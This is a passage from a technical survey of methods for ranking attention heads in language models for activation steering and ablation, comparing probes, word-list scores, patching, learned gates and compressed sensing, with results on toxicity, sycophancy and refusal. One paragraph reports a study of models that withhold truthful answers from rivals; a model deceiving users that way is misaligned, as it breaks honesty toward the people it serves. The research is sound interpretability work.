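A probe can separate two sets of examples using any difference between them, including one that doesn't affect what the model writes. *Locus* (Tallini, Basile and colleagues, 2026) instead looks for heads that push the model towards particular words. Its method, LocUS, uses the unembedding matrix, which has one vector for each token in the vocabulary. At the end of the network, the dot product of the normalised residual stream with a token's vector gives that token's score. If a head's contribution W_O,i o_i points along the vector for "terrible", it directly makes that word more likely.

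1. LocUS builds a word list from the contrast dataset. If a word has frequency p in one half and q in the other, its score is p log(p/q). The 70 highest-scoring words in each direction give a list of about 140. Users can also write the list themselves or have a language model generate it.
2. It records each head's contribution on a set of calibration examples and applies the model's final normalisation.
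3. It reconstructs these contributions from as few word vectors as possible, using an algorithm called simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit. The algorithm picks the word vector that correlates most with the contributions across all examples, finds the best fit, subtracts it and repeats the process on the remainder until it has 50 word vectors.
4. If y_n is the contribution on example n and ŷ_n its reconstruction, the head's score is the explained variance, e = 1 − Σ_n‖y_n − ŷ_n‖² / Σ_n‖y_n‖².
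5. It selects every head whose score is more than two standard deviations above the mean for the whole model. This gave between 32 and 49 heads in the 7B and 8B models.
6. Within each selected head, it restricts the difference-of-means vector to the directions of 20 words.

Basile, Maiorca and colleagues introduced the scoring method in *Head Pursuit* and tested it by reversing the sign of the chosen heads' contributions. In Mistral-7B, they scored heads for country names. Reversing the top eight heads noticeably reduced performance on trivia questions whose answer was a country, and less so on other questions. They also tried a simpler ranking, based on the average score country names receive when a head's output is passed through the unembedding matrix. Reversing the heads chosen this way reduced performance equally on both kinds of question.

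On prompts designed to provoke toxic replies, reversing 32 heads chosen for toxic words cut the number of toxic replies to 49% of its original level. Reversing heads chosen by the simpler ranking cut it to 68%, and reversing random heads from the same layers cut it to 95%. In this case, a score based only on content identified heads with a specific effect. Basile and colleagues warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can bias the selection.

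Doubling a head's output leaves its explained variance e unchanged, so a head that adds very little to the residual stream can outrank one that adds a lot. Explained variance therefore doesn't quite rank heads by how strongly they write a property, although Tallini and colleagues say it does. The score also covers only the direct route to the output vocabulary, so a middle-layer head may score near zero even if later layers turn its output into toxic words. The cut-off nearly always selects some heads. With normally distributed scores, about 23 of 1,024 heads would pass even if none specialised in anything.

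The word list can also include the wrong words. For sentiment in film reviews, the highest-scoring head in DeepSeek-7B matched "film", "movie", "shows", "story" and "series". The next head matched "really", "terrible", "quite", "great" and "wonderful", which is closer to sentiment. The top head had an explained variance of only 0.111, so most of its output lay outside the space of the listed words. Tallini and colleagues removed overly general terms by hand from some of the toxicity lists.

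### Results on toxicity, sentiment and sycophancy

Tallini and colleagues compared LocUS with difference-of-means steering in every layer, with ITI on the same number of heads, and with the single-layer method of Izawa and colleagues. They chose the steering strength that reduced the behaviour most on validation data, as long as the model kept 99% of its MMLU score and its perplexity no more than doubled. They measured perplexity, which is high when a model predicts text badly, on Wikipedia articles.

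In the table, toxicity is the percentage of toxic replies, sentiment is the percentage of film-review continuations that are positive, and sycophancy is a judge's score from 0 to 100. Lower is better for all three, including sentiment, because the goal of that task was to make the reviews negative.

| Behaviour and model | Unsteered | Every layer | ITI | Izawa and colleagues | LocUS | Perplexity, unsteered → LocUS |
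|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, Mistral-7B | 23.7 | 6.0 | 10.2 | 7.5 | 2.0 | 7.2 → 8.2 |
| Toxicity, DeepSeek-7B | 24.1 | 4.2 | 33.2 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 10.7 → 13.5 |
| Toxicity, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.2 | 2.8 | 14.5 | 11.5 | 2.0 | 9.4 → 14.3 |
| Sentiment, Mistral-7B | 63.0 | 25.4 | 44.4 | 55.2 | 0.9 | 6.8 → 11.6 |
| Sentiment, DeepSeek-7B | 65.8 | 36.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 0.7 | 8.3 → 13.8 |
| Sentiment, Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 | 31.8 | 18.5 | 51.8 | 11.9 | 8.5 → 13.6 |
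| Sycophancy, Mistral-7B | 66.5 | 61.5 | 58.5 | 68.0 | 52.0 | 7.2 → 8.7 |
| Sycophancy, DeepSeek-7B | 57.0 | 41.5 | 37.4 | 53.4 | 14.9 | 10.7 → 20.4 |
| Sycophancy, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.9 | 82.5 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 83.8 | 9.4 → 11.4 |

LocUS reduced the behaviour most in seven of the nine cases, and MMLU scores fell by at most 0.6 points. It also beat steering at every layer on all three tasks in a 67B DeepSeek model, where it selected about 3% of the 6,080 heads.

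LocUS also made the text less fluent. Perplexity rose by at least 60% in all three sentiment tests. In DeepSeek-7B, where sycophancy fell furthest, it almost doubled, coming close to the limit above which Tallini and colleagues regard text as degraded. Steering every layer in the same test raised perplexity only from 10.7 to 11.4. Part of LocUS's advantage may therefore come from pushing perplexity closer to the limit, and a comparison at equal perplexity would be more informative.

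No version of LocUS reduced sycophancy in Llama-3.1-8B at any strength. Tallini and colleagues consider this a failure of difference-of-means steering in general, since the other methods hardly changed the score either. They also say LocUS suits only behaviours that show up in word choice. This cannot be the whole explanation, because steering at every layer uses no word list and also failed. Genadi and colleagues more than halved another form of sycophancy in the smaller Llama 3.2 3B by editing heads, so the problem may be specific to Llama-3.1-8B or to this test.

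Tallini and colleagues ran an ablation to separate the effect of choosing heads from the effect of restricting the vector to word directions. Choosing heads alone beat steering at every layer in all nine cases, and they attribute most of the gain to this step. Adding the word restriction improved the result further in five cases and made it slightly worse in four.

The opposite combination, restricting the vector to word directions in every layer without choosing heads, reduced positive reviews in Mistral-7B to 0.8% with a perplexity of 7.9, compared with 0.9% and 11.6 for LocUS. For sentiment in that model, choosing the right words seems to have made choosing heads unnecessary. For sycophancy in DeepSeek-7B, however, the word restriction alone barely lowered the score, to 55.9. Choosing heads alone lowered it to 31.5, and doing both lowered it to 14.9.

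### Similarity to a concept vector

Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2025), in *From Concepts to Components*, rank heads without a word list or a classifier. Their method, Scalable Attention Module Discovery (SAMD), starts with a vector v for a concept. This can be a difference of means, an unembedding vector or a direction from a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into a large number of features. The score of head i is its average cosine similarity with that vector over a set of prompts that express the concept:

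s_i = mean over prompts p of cos(W_O,i o_i(p), v).

Scoring every head takes one pass per prompt. For the concept "French" in Gemma-2-2B, which has 208 heads, Su and colleagues used about 100 prompts and kept the top five heads because their scores were clearly higher than the rest. All five were in the later layers. Multiplying their contributions by −1 reduced the share of French questions that the model answered in French from 85.4% to 1.7%. Steering with the autoencoder direction itself reduced it to 4.0% at best.

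The heads for "San Francisco" had a less specific effect. Reversing their contributions led the model to list New York City and London among five cities in California. Su and colleagues suspect that the autoencoder feature covers more than one concept, in which case the heads chosen using it would too.

Cosine similarity, like explained variance, ignores the size of a head's contribution. It also compares heads from every layer with one vector, typically taken from the final layer. This comparison works only if the direction means the same thing throughout the network, and it probably undervalues early heads. Izawa and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each head only with a vector from its own layer. Choosing between French and English is an easy case because the concept is close to the output vocabulary. For reasoning, a less tangible concept, amplifying the selected heads improved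 results on school mathematics problems by only 1.6%.

### Information without control

Probe accuracy cannot establish control. Setting a head's slice of the output projection, W_O,i, to zero removes the head's influence on the model but leaves its output o_i, and therefore the probe's accuracy, unchanged.

A head's output can carry information that the head does nothing with. A signal that earlier layers wrote into the residual stream can pass through the values into the outputs of dozens of later heads. In a GQA model, the shared values presumably make probe accuracies within a KV group more alike. LocUS and SAMD are less prone to this problem because they measure what a head adds to the stream after the output projection, but they also don't show whether later layers use or cancel it.

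*COMPASS* (2026), a paper on steering mathematical reasoning, provides the clearest evidence that heads whose outputs predict a property can be poor places to steer it. Steering the heads that best predicted whether an answer was correct lowered accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark from 40.8% to 23.6% in Llama-3.1-8B, and from 53.8% to 30.6% in Qwen3-4B. Steering heads chosen for their effect on the next token's scores consistently improved accuracy on several benchmarks, so steering could improve correctness, but the choice of heads mattered.

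Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026), in *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, found that steering gave no consistent improvement, whether the heads were selected or random. They trained a model with three million parameters on a number puzzle in which the player combines six numbers to reach a target and can backtrack from dead ends. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be correct with an AUC of about 0.94. But in the main steering test on 256 problems, no setting corrected more than five answers, and the settings that corrected five also spoiled three or four. Steering all 22 available heads along probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven.

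This result is weaker evidence about head selection than it first appears. Nwadike and colleagues also optimised vectors directly to make correct answers more likely, and these didn't work reliably either. Perhaps no fixed vector can make a tiny model better at arithmetic search, in which case no ranking could have succeeded.

Two other papers found the same gap outside individual heads. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to separate the features that both a probe and the model rely on from those that affect only the probe's prediction. Removing the shared features changed the model's output far more often than removing the same number of probe-only or random features.

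*The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examined models that had to answer either an ally or a rival. A linear classifier recovered the truth perfectly from the activations, but small shifts along the classifier's direction had no effect in two versions of the model. One version gave rivals no truthful answers in 1,000 trials at any strength tested. The evidence is weaker for larger shifts.

The assumption therefore seems safest for behaviours that consist mostly of using certain words, and weak for correctness. *Interpreting and Steering for Safe and Correct Code Generation* (Yan and Yao, 2026) also found almost no correlation between a head's probe rank and its causal effect in code generation.

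### Contrast data that differ in more than one way

Even as a measure of information, a ranking depends on the quality of its contrast dataset. If every example of the target behaviour has the answer C and every neutral example has the answer A, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the letter. Validation accuracy won't reveal the mistake, because the validation examples have the same flaw.

Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, tested for this with NormBank, a dataset of actions that are taboo, normal or expected in a given situation. They built steering vectors from multiple-choice prompts in which A meant taboo, B normal and C expected. Then they changed what the letters meant and applied the same vectors. In one version, A meant expected, B taboo and C normal. A vector pointing towards "expected" should now favour A.

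Instead, the vectors mostly followed the old letters. With the original lettering, steering in the residual stream moved the model's preference towards the target by 4.63 on a log-likelihood scale. After the lettering changed, it moved the preference 3.00 towards the old letter and 0.33 away from the intended meaning. An ITI-style method, which ranked heads by probe accuracy, also followed the letters more than the meanings in all three models tested.

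The problem varies by dataset and model. On MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence implies another, the answer letters outweighed meaning overall, but not in Qwen2.5. Meaning outweighed the letters on Social Chemistry 101, a dataset of moral judgements. Gao and colleagues conclude that a gain under one answer format does not by itself identify what the edit controls. Shuffling the letters across training examples would remove this particular confound.

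Open-ended text has subtler versions of this problem, such as differences in length, topic or prompt wording. Yan and Yao controlled for prompt wording by taking the secure and vulnerable programs in each training pair from the same prompt.

### Small validation sets and near-ties

Zhan and colleagues had only 82 TruthfulQA questions for validation, or roughly 600 question-answer pairs. If the pairs were independent, a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 1.6 percentage points. But answers to the same question resemble one another. If each question effectively counts as one observation, the standard error is 4.4 points. An error that large could easily change the ranking of many heads.

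Picking the best of many heads makes this worse. If 1,024 heads carried no information and each had a 50% chance of guessing right on each of 82 examples, with errors independent across heads and examples, the best head would be expected to score about 68%. Real heads make correlated errors, which lowers this figure, but an unimpressive top score on a small validation set is still very weak evidence that the head carries information. Zhan and colleagues also report that halving the training data hurt ITI much more than REAL.

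Noise affects a ranking most when the heads' true scores are close together. Yan and Yao trained probes to distinguish secure from vulnerable code in Llama-3.1-8B. For faulty checks of security certificates, 960 of the 1,024 heads reached at least 65% accuracy, but only about 79 pairs were held out for validation, so a ranking of the top 32 would depend heavily on which pairs were held out. For path traversal, a flaw that exposes files outside the intended folder, no head reached 65%, although probes on whole layers did well for every vulnerability type. The residual stream therefore contained information about path traversal that was barely available in any single head.

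*Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) reports a similar spread for information about whether a model's answers are correct. The top 526 of 960 heads, ranked by individual predictive score, accounted for 80% of the total score. If all heads had scored equally, it would have taken 768. No small group of heads therefore accounts for most of the total, but this doesn't show that 526 heads are necessary, because the total counts information more than once when several heads share it.

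One can test a ranking's stability by repeating it with new data splits or random seeds and comparing the selected heads. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) did this for image encoders, using a ranking that relies on a learned dictionary of features. In CLIP, a model that matches images with captions, retraining the dictionaries left the selected heads unchanged. In InternVL's image encoder, the overlap between two runs (shared heads divided by all heads selected in either run) fell from 100% in the shallowest selected layer to 25% in the deepest. Editing the selected heads also had no effect in that encoder, which suggests there may have been no localised mechanism to find. A stable ranking can still be confounded, because heads that track the answer letter could rank highest in every split.

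## Ranking heads by their causal effect

A causal ranking scores each head by how much the model's behaviour changes when the head's output is changed. A head therefore scores zero if nothing else in the model uses its information, however well a probe can read that information. Causal rankings take more compute than probes, and scoring heads one at a time can still miss heads that matter only in combination.

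### Ablation and activation patching

Both methods need a number that measures how strongly the model leans towards the target behaviour. Suppose p is an ordinary prompt, p′ is a matching prompt that brings out the behaviour, and r and r′ are the model's responses to them. Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues (2026), in *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation*, use the log-ratio

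M = log P(r′ | p) − log P(r | p).

M rises as the ordinary prompt becomes more likely to produce the response that shows the behaviour. For one-word answers, it reduces to the difference between two logits. If head i outputs o_i on p and o_i′ on p′, its two effects are

- ablation: A_i = M(o_i ← 0) − M(o_i)
- activation patching: Δ_i = M(o_i ← o_i′) − M(o_i).

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues leave out the last term, M(o_i). It is the same for every head, so the ranking doesn't change.

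Ablation and patching can rank the same head very differently. Suppose a head does nothing when the model writes prose but makes it write verse when the prompt asks for verse. Ablating the head on a prose prompt has no effect, but patching in its output from the verse prompt may have a large one. Patching is therefore the more natural way to rank heads for adding a behaviour, and ablation for finding the heads that an existing ability depends on. Ablating a head by setting its output to zero can also do damage unrelated to the behaviour, because the head may never produce that output normally. Replacing the output with its average reduces this risk.

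Patching needs matched pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair should have the same number of tokens so that every activation has a counterpart at the same position.

### The gradient estimate and its sign

Attribution patching treats M as a straight line near the unpatched output. If g_i is the gradient of M with respect to o_i on the ordinary prompt, then

M(o_i′) ≈ M(o_i) + g_i · (o_i′ − o_i),

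and subtracting M(o_i) gives the estimated effect:

Δ̂_i = g_i · (o_i′ − o_i).

The difference is the patched-in output minus the original one. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) print it this way in *AtP*, but Sankaranarayanan and colleagues print the reverse. For example, if M = 2o and a patch raises o from 1 to 4, M rises from 2 to 8. The first version gives 2 × 3 = 6, which is the true change, while the reversed version gives −6. Anyone who implemented the reversed formula would rank the heads that most oppose the behaviour first. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because Sankaranarayanan and colleagues got nearly the same results from attribution patching as from real patching.

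Kramár and colleagues rank heads by absolute value, which makes sense for finding every head involved in a behaviour but hides the sign. The sign matters for steering, because moving a head with a negative score towards its output on p′ would probably weaken the behaviour.

With 1,024 heads and 50 prompt pairs, activation patching takes 51,200 patched forward passes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes and one backward pass per pair, or 150 passes, because a single backward pass gives the gradient for every head. For the 16,128 heads of Llama 3 405B, activation patching would take 806,400 passes and attribution patching would still take 150. Scoring two long responses instead of a single token roughly doubles all these pass counts.

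### Where the estimate is weak

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues say that the estimate correlates less well with the true effect at the first and last layers. Kramár and colleagues describe two further problems that both make important components look unimportant.

Gradient estimates can underestimate a patch's effect when attention is saturated. Suppose a head puts 99.75% of its attention on one token, and a patched key lowers that token's score by 8. The token's weight falls to about 12%, a drop of 88 percentage points, but the gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 2. This error mostly affects rankings of queries and keys, because head outputs come after the softmax of their own layer. Kramár and colleagues fix it by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the network, which adds less than two forward passes. The problem may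 be less common for larger patches. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a model's whole state at a site kept 90% of its effect when the attention weights were frozen.

The other problem is cancellation. If a head raises M by 1.0 directly and lowers it by 0.9 through later layers, its true effect is 0.1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 1.0 − 0.99 = 0.01, a tenth of the true effect. To correct for this, Kramár and colleagues repeat the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute estimates.

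Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the patched component itself. With δ = o_i′ − o_i and H the matrix of second derivatives of M, the error is ½ δᵀHδ plus smaller terms. Dividing the main term by the estimate gives a reliability score,

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂_i|).

A score near 1 means the error may be as large as the estimate. Adding ½ δᵀHδ to the estimate removes the main error, and a five-step version of this correction reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B. But computing R for one head takes a forward pass and two backward passes, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact effect. For ranking heads, it seems simpler to patch those with doubtful estimates.

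The estimate is much better at finding the strongest heads than at ordering the rest. *Which Attention Heads are like the Human Head?* (2026) compared it with real patching in Llama-3.1-70B. Estimated and true effects had a correlation of 0.983, but their rank orders had a correlation of only 0.60. The top 20 heads overlapped by 95% and the top 150 by 91%, which is good enough for a shortlist. Kramár and colleagues recommend working down the list and running real patching on the top candidates to remove false positives. To check for missed heads, they patch random subsets of the remainder.

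### Generative Causal Mediation

Most patching studies use behaviours that can be measured from a single token. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues developed Generative Causal Mediation (GCM) for behaviours spread over a long response. GCM computes M for each head over whole responses of about 128 tokens, then steers the heads with the highest scores.

They tested it on Qwen1.5-14B-Chat, OLMo-2-13B and SOLAR-10.7B, with 50 prompt pairs for each of three tasks:

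- **Inducing refusal.** One prompt asks for instructions to plant a flower, and its partner asks for instructions to plant a bomb.
- **Reducing sycophancy.** The user asks for a critique of a haiku after saying "I love this haiku" or "I hate this haiku".
- **Writing in verse.** The system prompt asks for prose or for verse.

The study compared five ways of ranking heads: activation patching, attribution patching, knockouts (ablation to zero), ITI's linear probes and random choice. It also compared three ways of steering. Difference steering adds a difference-of-means vector. Mean steering overwrites the head's output with its scaled average on the target prompts. ReFT trains a small low-rank edit. For each combination, the study tested 12 fractions of heads, from 1% to 100%, and ten strengths, for 16,200 experiments in total. A response counted as a success only if the judge, Llama-3.1-70B,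 gave it full marks for showing the behaviour, staying on topic and being fluent.

The table gives average success rates over all fractions and strengths. The rows for steering methods and tasks are averages of the published results.

| Results included | Activation patching | Attribution patching | Probes | Random heads | Knockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
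| Difference steering | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| Mean steering | 0.39 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| ReFT | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Refusal | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Sycophancy | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| Verse | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.16 |

Attribution patching did as well as real patching with a tiny fraction of the compute. Both beat probes when used with difference steering, but the advantage almost disappeared with the other two methods. Knockouts did worst overall but also beat probes with difference steering, so they can still be useful.

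The averages include many settings that nobody would choose, such as applying ten times the vector to every head, so they favor rankings that work over a wide range of settings. Peak performance was much higher. With difference steering on fewer than 10% of heads, the best of the three causal rankings reached at least 94% in eight of the nine combinations of model and task, and 64% in the ninth, refusal in SOLAR.

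Probes beat both patching methods in five of the 27 combinations of model, task and steering method. Three of the five used mean steering: verse in Qwen (0.45 against 0.20 for activation patching), verse in SOLAR (0.33 against 0.13) and sycophancy in SOLAR (0.61 against 0.46). The other two were refusal in OLMo, with difference steering (0.58 against 0.55) and with ReFT (0.31 against 0.24). One possible reason for the mean steering results is that patching inserts the output from one matched prompt, while mean steering inserts an average over many. A head whose output depends heavily on the question could do well under patching and badly under mean steering. Probes give high scores to heads whose outputs consistently separate the two kinds of prompt, so the average may represent those heads better.

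Sankaranarayanan and colleagues report p-values below 0.001 for both patching methods against both baselines. These probably overstate the certainty, because the test treats 3,240 settings as independent observations even though they share the same prompts and neighbouring settings share most of their heads.

The main results also come from the same 50 prompts used to choose the heads and build the vectors. On new datasets, success fell to 10–30% for sycophancy, 40–80% for refusal and 20–80% for verse. Sycophancy had looked like the easiest task, since steering a random 3% of heads reached 100% success on the original prompts. The new sycophancy prompts contained experts' opinions instead of haiku, so the original vectors may have captured something closer to the difference between "love" and "hate".

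Choosing heads was not always necessary. For some models and tasks, adding the difference vector to every head at its original size (a strength of 1) worked about as well as adding a stronger one to selected heads, on both the old and the new prompts. Steering every head sometimes made responses less fluent or relevant, but steering selected heads wasn't reliably less damaging. Steering the heads chosen by the rankings that found the smallest effective sets tended to cause the largest losses on MMLU, while steering every head at a strength of 1 caused little loss. A few heads probably need much stronger steering to have the same effect.

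### Ranking by trial

The most direct way to find good steering sites is to steer each head and measure the effect. PASTA, the method from *Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (2023), does this for attention steering, in which a user marks part of a prompt and selected heads attend less to everything else. To select the heads, PASTA steers one at a time and measures the model's performance on a small training set. It repeats this for several tasks and keeps only the heads that rank in the top k for every task.

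This ranking is based on the actual edit, so it doesn't rely on the assumption that a head with a large patching effect will also respond well to steering, but it takes a lot of compute. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) puts it at one forward pass per head and example, or 1,024,000 passes for Llama-3.1-8B with the original 1,000 examples. Tasks with long generated answers need more. The paper's comparison therefore used only 10 or 11 examples per task. With ten examples, each scored right or wrong, a head can get only 11 different scores, so many of the 1,024 heads will tie. In *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026), PASTA's search took about two hours, compared with one or two minutes for a selection method that doesn't test each head.

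*Model Tells Itself Where to Attend* (2024) reduces the number of tests by searching layers first. It steers all the heads of one layer at a time, picks the best l layers and tests individual heads only there. For a model with L layers of H heads, this takes L + lH tests instead of LH. With l = 6 and 32 layers of 32 heads, it takes 224 tests instead of 1,024. The search could miss a useful head if the same edit works badly on the other heads in its layer.

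### Learned weights and gates

Training can also choose the heads. *LoFiT* (2024) multiplies each head's output by a trainable vector:

o_i ← (1 + a_i) ⊙ o_i,

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. It trains all the a_i on the target task with the rest of the model frozen, and a penalty on their absolute values pushes most of them towards zero. The length of a_i is the head's score. LoFiT then discards these scaling vectors and trains a fixed offset vector for each of the top heads.

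LoFiT users must fix the number of heads to keep before training the offsets. *Joint Localization and Activation Editing for Low-Resource Fine-Tuning* (2025) introduced JoLA, which selects heads and trains their edits together. Each head gets an additive edit and a multiplicative one, each with its own gate between 0 and 1. During training, the gates are random variables that can be exactly 0 or exactly 1, and a penalty favours 0. JoLA drops heads whose gates have an expected value near 0, so training determines how many heads remain, although the number still depends on the strength of the penalty.

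These methods are closely related to attribution patching. If a gate s multiplies o_i, the derivative of M with respect to s at s = 1 is g_i · o_i. The attribution estimate for ablating the head is g_i · (0 − o_i), which is the same number with the opposite sign. Gate training therefore starts with information similar to a first-order ablation score, but it then updates all the gates together, so each head's score can reflect changes to the others.

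Zhan and colleagues argue that LoFiT's learned scores may not be robust or generalise well. If two heads do the same job, a sparsity penalty can keep either one, so the choice may depend on the random seed. Ren, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?*, partly address this by training gates twice, once with a penalty on open gates and once with a reward for them. They call a head "facilitating" if its gate stays open both times, "interfering" if its gate closes even when training rewards open gates, and "irrelevant" if its gate opens or closes depending on the penalty or reward. A duplicate head could easily be labelled irrelevant. Their formula also labels heads whose gates change between runs as interfering, which contradicts their description, so the code is worth checking before reusing the method.

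### Heads that duplicate or compensate for each other

Suppose either of two heads is enough for a task. Ablating one has no effect and ablating both destroys the ability, so a single-head ranking gives each head a score of zero. If the task needs both heads, ablating either one destroys the ability, and the two scores add up to twice the total effect. Real models contain a mixture of these cases. GPT-2 small has "backup" heads, which take over the copying of a name when the heads that normally do it are ablated.

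Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, gives an example of duplication in a 51-million-parameter model trained to retrieve a code word from earlier in the text. Unedited, the model retrieved 84.3% of code words. Four heads in the first layer attended to the code word. Ablating them one at a time reduced accuracy to 83.1%, 80.7%, 77.2% and 59.6%. Ablating all four together reduced it to 15.1%, a loss of 69.2 points, whereas the four separate losses add up to 36.6 points. Ablating a random set of heads in the same layer also left accuracy at 83.1%, so the weakest of the four looked no more important than that random set.

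Xu's experiments on Pythia-410M, which has 384 heads, show that an incomplete set of heads can badly understate a group's effect. The task was induction, in which the model should predict B after seeing A B and later A again.

| Heads ablated | Accuracy | Share of baseline lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.7% | – |
| 6 heads with the most varied output over training | 2.1% | 43% |
| 3 heads with an induction attention pattern | 0.85% | 77% |
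| 8 heads with a strong induction pattern | 0.10% | 97% |
| 11 heads with at least a moderate induction pattern | 0.0% | 100% |

Ablating three heads did more damage than ablating the first six, so the choice of heads mattered more than their number. This gives reason to doubt that the other heads compensated for the loss of the six. The six came from a ranking that uses no information about the task, and most of them attended to the current or previous token. The eleven came from a screen of all heads for attention to the token after the earlier A. Neither method ranked heads by causal effect. The screen also selected a head that attended mainly to the first token of the text and only secondarily to the induction target, but ablating it alone halved accuracy.

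These results need caution because the baseline is low. An accuracy of 3.7% is about 74 correct answers out of 2,000. In Pythia-1B, where the baseline was 4.05%, ablating one random set of heads from the same layers raised accuracy to 36.05%. Eight other random sets gave accuracies from 0.65% to 28.3%, with an average of 8.0%. Some heads evidently suppress induction, and a single random control can be very misleading when the model rarely succeeds without ablation.

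Single-head scores are still useful for choosing a set of heads. In *Representations in Motion* (2026), patching most heads individually did little or nothing, but patching a handful of the top-ranked heads together recovered most of the behavioural effect. Patching the same number of random heads recovered almost none of it. Testing the chosen heads together is essential because the sum of their individual scores can be far below or above their joint effect.

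### Searching for sets of heads

There are too many possible sets of heads to test them all, so researchers use shortcuts. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025) first patches heads individually, then learns a sparse on-off mask over all of them. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), Li, Khargonekar and Shen choose sets that score well on both removing an effect when ablated and restoring it in both directions when patched. They used prompts that varied only in how often and in what order two symbols appeared. In Pythia-410M, ablating sets of 1 to 12 heads removed 65.5–91.6% of the influence of the symbol counts. Ablating eight heads chosen on yes/no symbols also reduced accuracy on ordinary-language questions about which state more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 points for random heads from the same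 layers.

In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) test heads only in groups. Compressed sensing recovers a long list of numbers from a few combined measurements when most of the numbers are close to zero.

1. Choose a random set of heads, ablate them all and measure accuracy on about 100 questions.
2. Repeat this 100 to 400 times, so that each head is absent about equally often.
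3. Model the accuracies as y = β₀ + Φx + noise. Each row of Φ records which heads were absent, and x_i is the effect of removing head i.
4. Estimate x with Lasso regression, which minimises the squared error plus a penalty λ Σ|x_i|. The penalty sets most effects to zero.
5. Select the heads with the most negative values, usually five.

They compared this with two exhaustive searches in a model with 1,024 heads. The one-round search ablates each head once and selects the five whose ablation causes the largest losses. The greedy search ablates the most damaging head, retests all the others with that head still ablated, and repeats this until it has selected five. The table gives the drop in task accuracy, in percentage points, after ablating the five selected heads.

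| Capability | Greedy search (5,120 evaluations) | One round (1,024 evaluations) | Compressed sensing (evaluations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.4 | 47.9 | 48.4 (100) |
| Code | 20.0 | 17.0 | 16.0 (200) |
| Swearing | 87.5 | 59.9 | 85.4 (200) |
| Rhyming | 59.3 | 43.4 | 34.5 (100) |

For all four capabilities, the greedy search found a more damaging set of heads than the one-round search did. Retesting after each removal can expose heads that had been duplicating the one removed, so the gap between the two searches roughly indicates how much single-head scores miss. The gap was almost 28 points for swearing, and compressed sensing closed nearly all of it with a fifth as many evaluations as the one-round search.

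This is a little surprising, because the regression assumes that the effects of heads add up. The random sets probably help. If heads A and B duplicate each other, removing A makes a difference only when B is also absent, which happens in some of the random sets but never in a single-head test. The regression can then give both heads a negative value without modelling their interaction.

The exact list of heads is less reliable than its effect. With 100 evaluations, the method recovered on average a third of the top five mathematics heads found by the one-round search, and with 300 it recovered just over half. Bair and colleagues point out that two heads accounted for most of the effect, a loss of 35 points, and the others mattered much less. Results also varied between runs. In Qwen2.5-14B, the loss in swearing averaged 32.6 points, with a standard deviation of 30.2.

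Ablation also finds heads that almost every task depends on. Removing one head in the second layer of Llama-3.1-8B reduced mathematics accuracy by 81.3 points, code by 63.4 and general benchmarks by 37.9, and often made the model repeat itself. Without a comparison on unrelated tasks, such a head would look specific to mathematics. Bair and colleagues filter out these "universal heads". The task-specific heads are necessary but not sufficient, since the model performed poorly when Bair and colleagues kept them and ablated most of the others.

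### Which ranking to use

The costs below are for a model with 1,024 heads.

| Situation | Ranking to try first | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts that do and don't bring out the behaviour | Attribution patching, then real patching of the top 100 heads | 150 passes plus 5,000 for 50 pairs |
| Matched prompts, but no memory for gradients | Activation patching in a few promising layers | 50 passes per head for 50 pairs |
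| A scored task without matched prompts, to find what an ability depends on | Compressed sensing | 100–400 evaluations of the task |
| A scored task and a fixed kind of edit | Trial steering, layers first | About 220 evaluations of the task |
| Hundreds of labelled examples and a willingness to train | LoFiT or JoLA | One or two training runs |
| Labelled text only, or a behaviour that consists mostly of word choice | Probes or word-list scores | One pass per example |

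For most steering projects, attribution patching followed by real patching is the best default. It takes about a tenth of the compute of patching everything, and nothing in GCM's results suggests that it reduces accuracy. If the plan is to overwrite head outputs with an average, probes are also worth trying, since they often performed best in that setting. For correctness and reasoning, where probe rankings have done badly, a causal score is worth the extra compute. *COMPASS* notes that a difference-of-means vector exists for every head, including heads whose effect on the output opposes the intended one.

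Whichever ranking is used first, the final choice of heads should depend on how well steering the whole set works on new prompts. The test should also include two baselines: several random sets of heads from the same layers, and a low-strength edit to all heads. If the chosen heads do no better than these baselines, a more elaborate ranking is unlikely to help.

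## Choosing key-value groups in grouped-query models

The rankings described so far score query heads. In a GQA model that isn't always enough, because an edit to a cached key or value reaches every query head in the KV group. Planning such an edit requires a score for each group, found by combining the scores of its heads or by measuring the group directly. Different methods can lead to different choices of group.

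### When the group must be the unit

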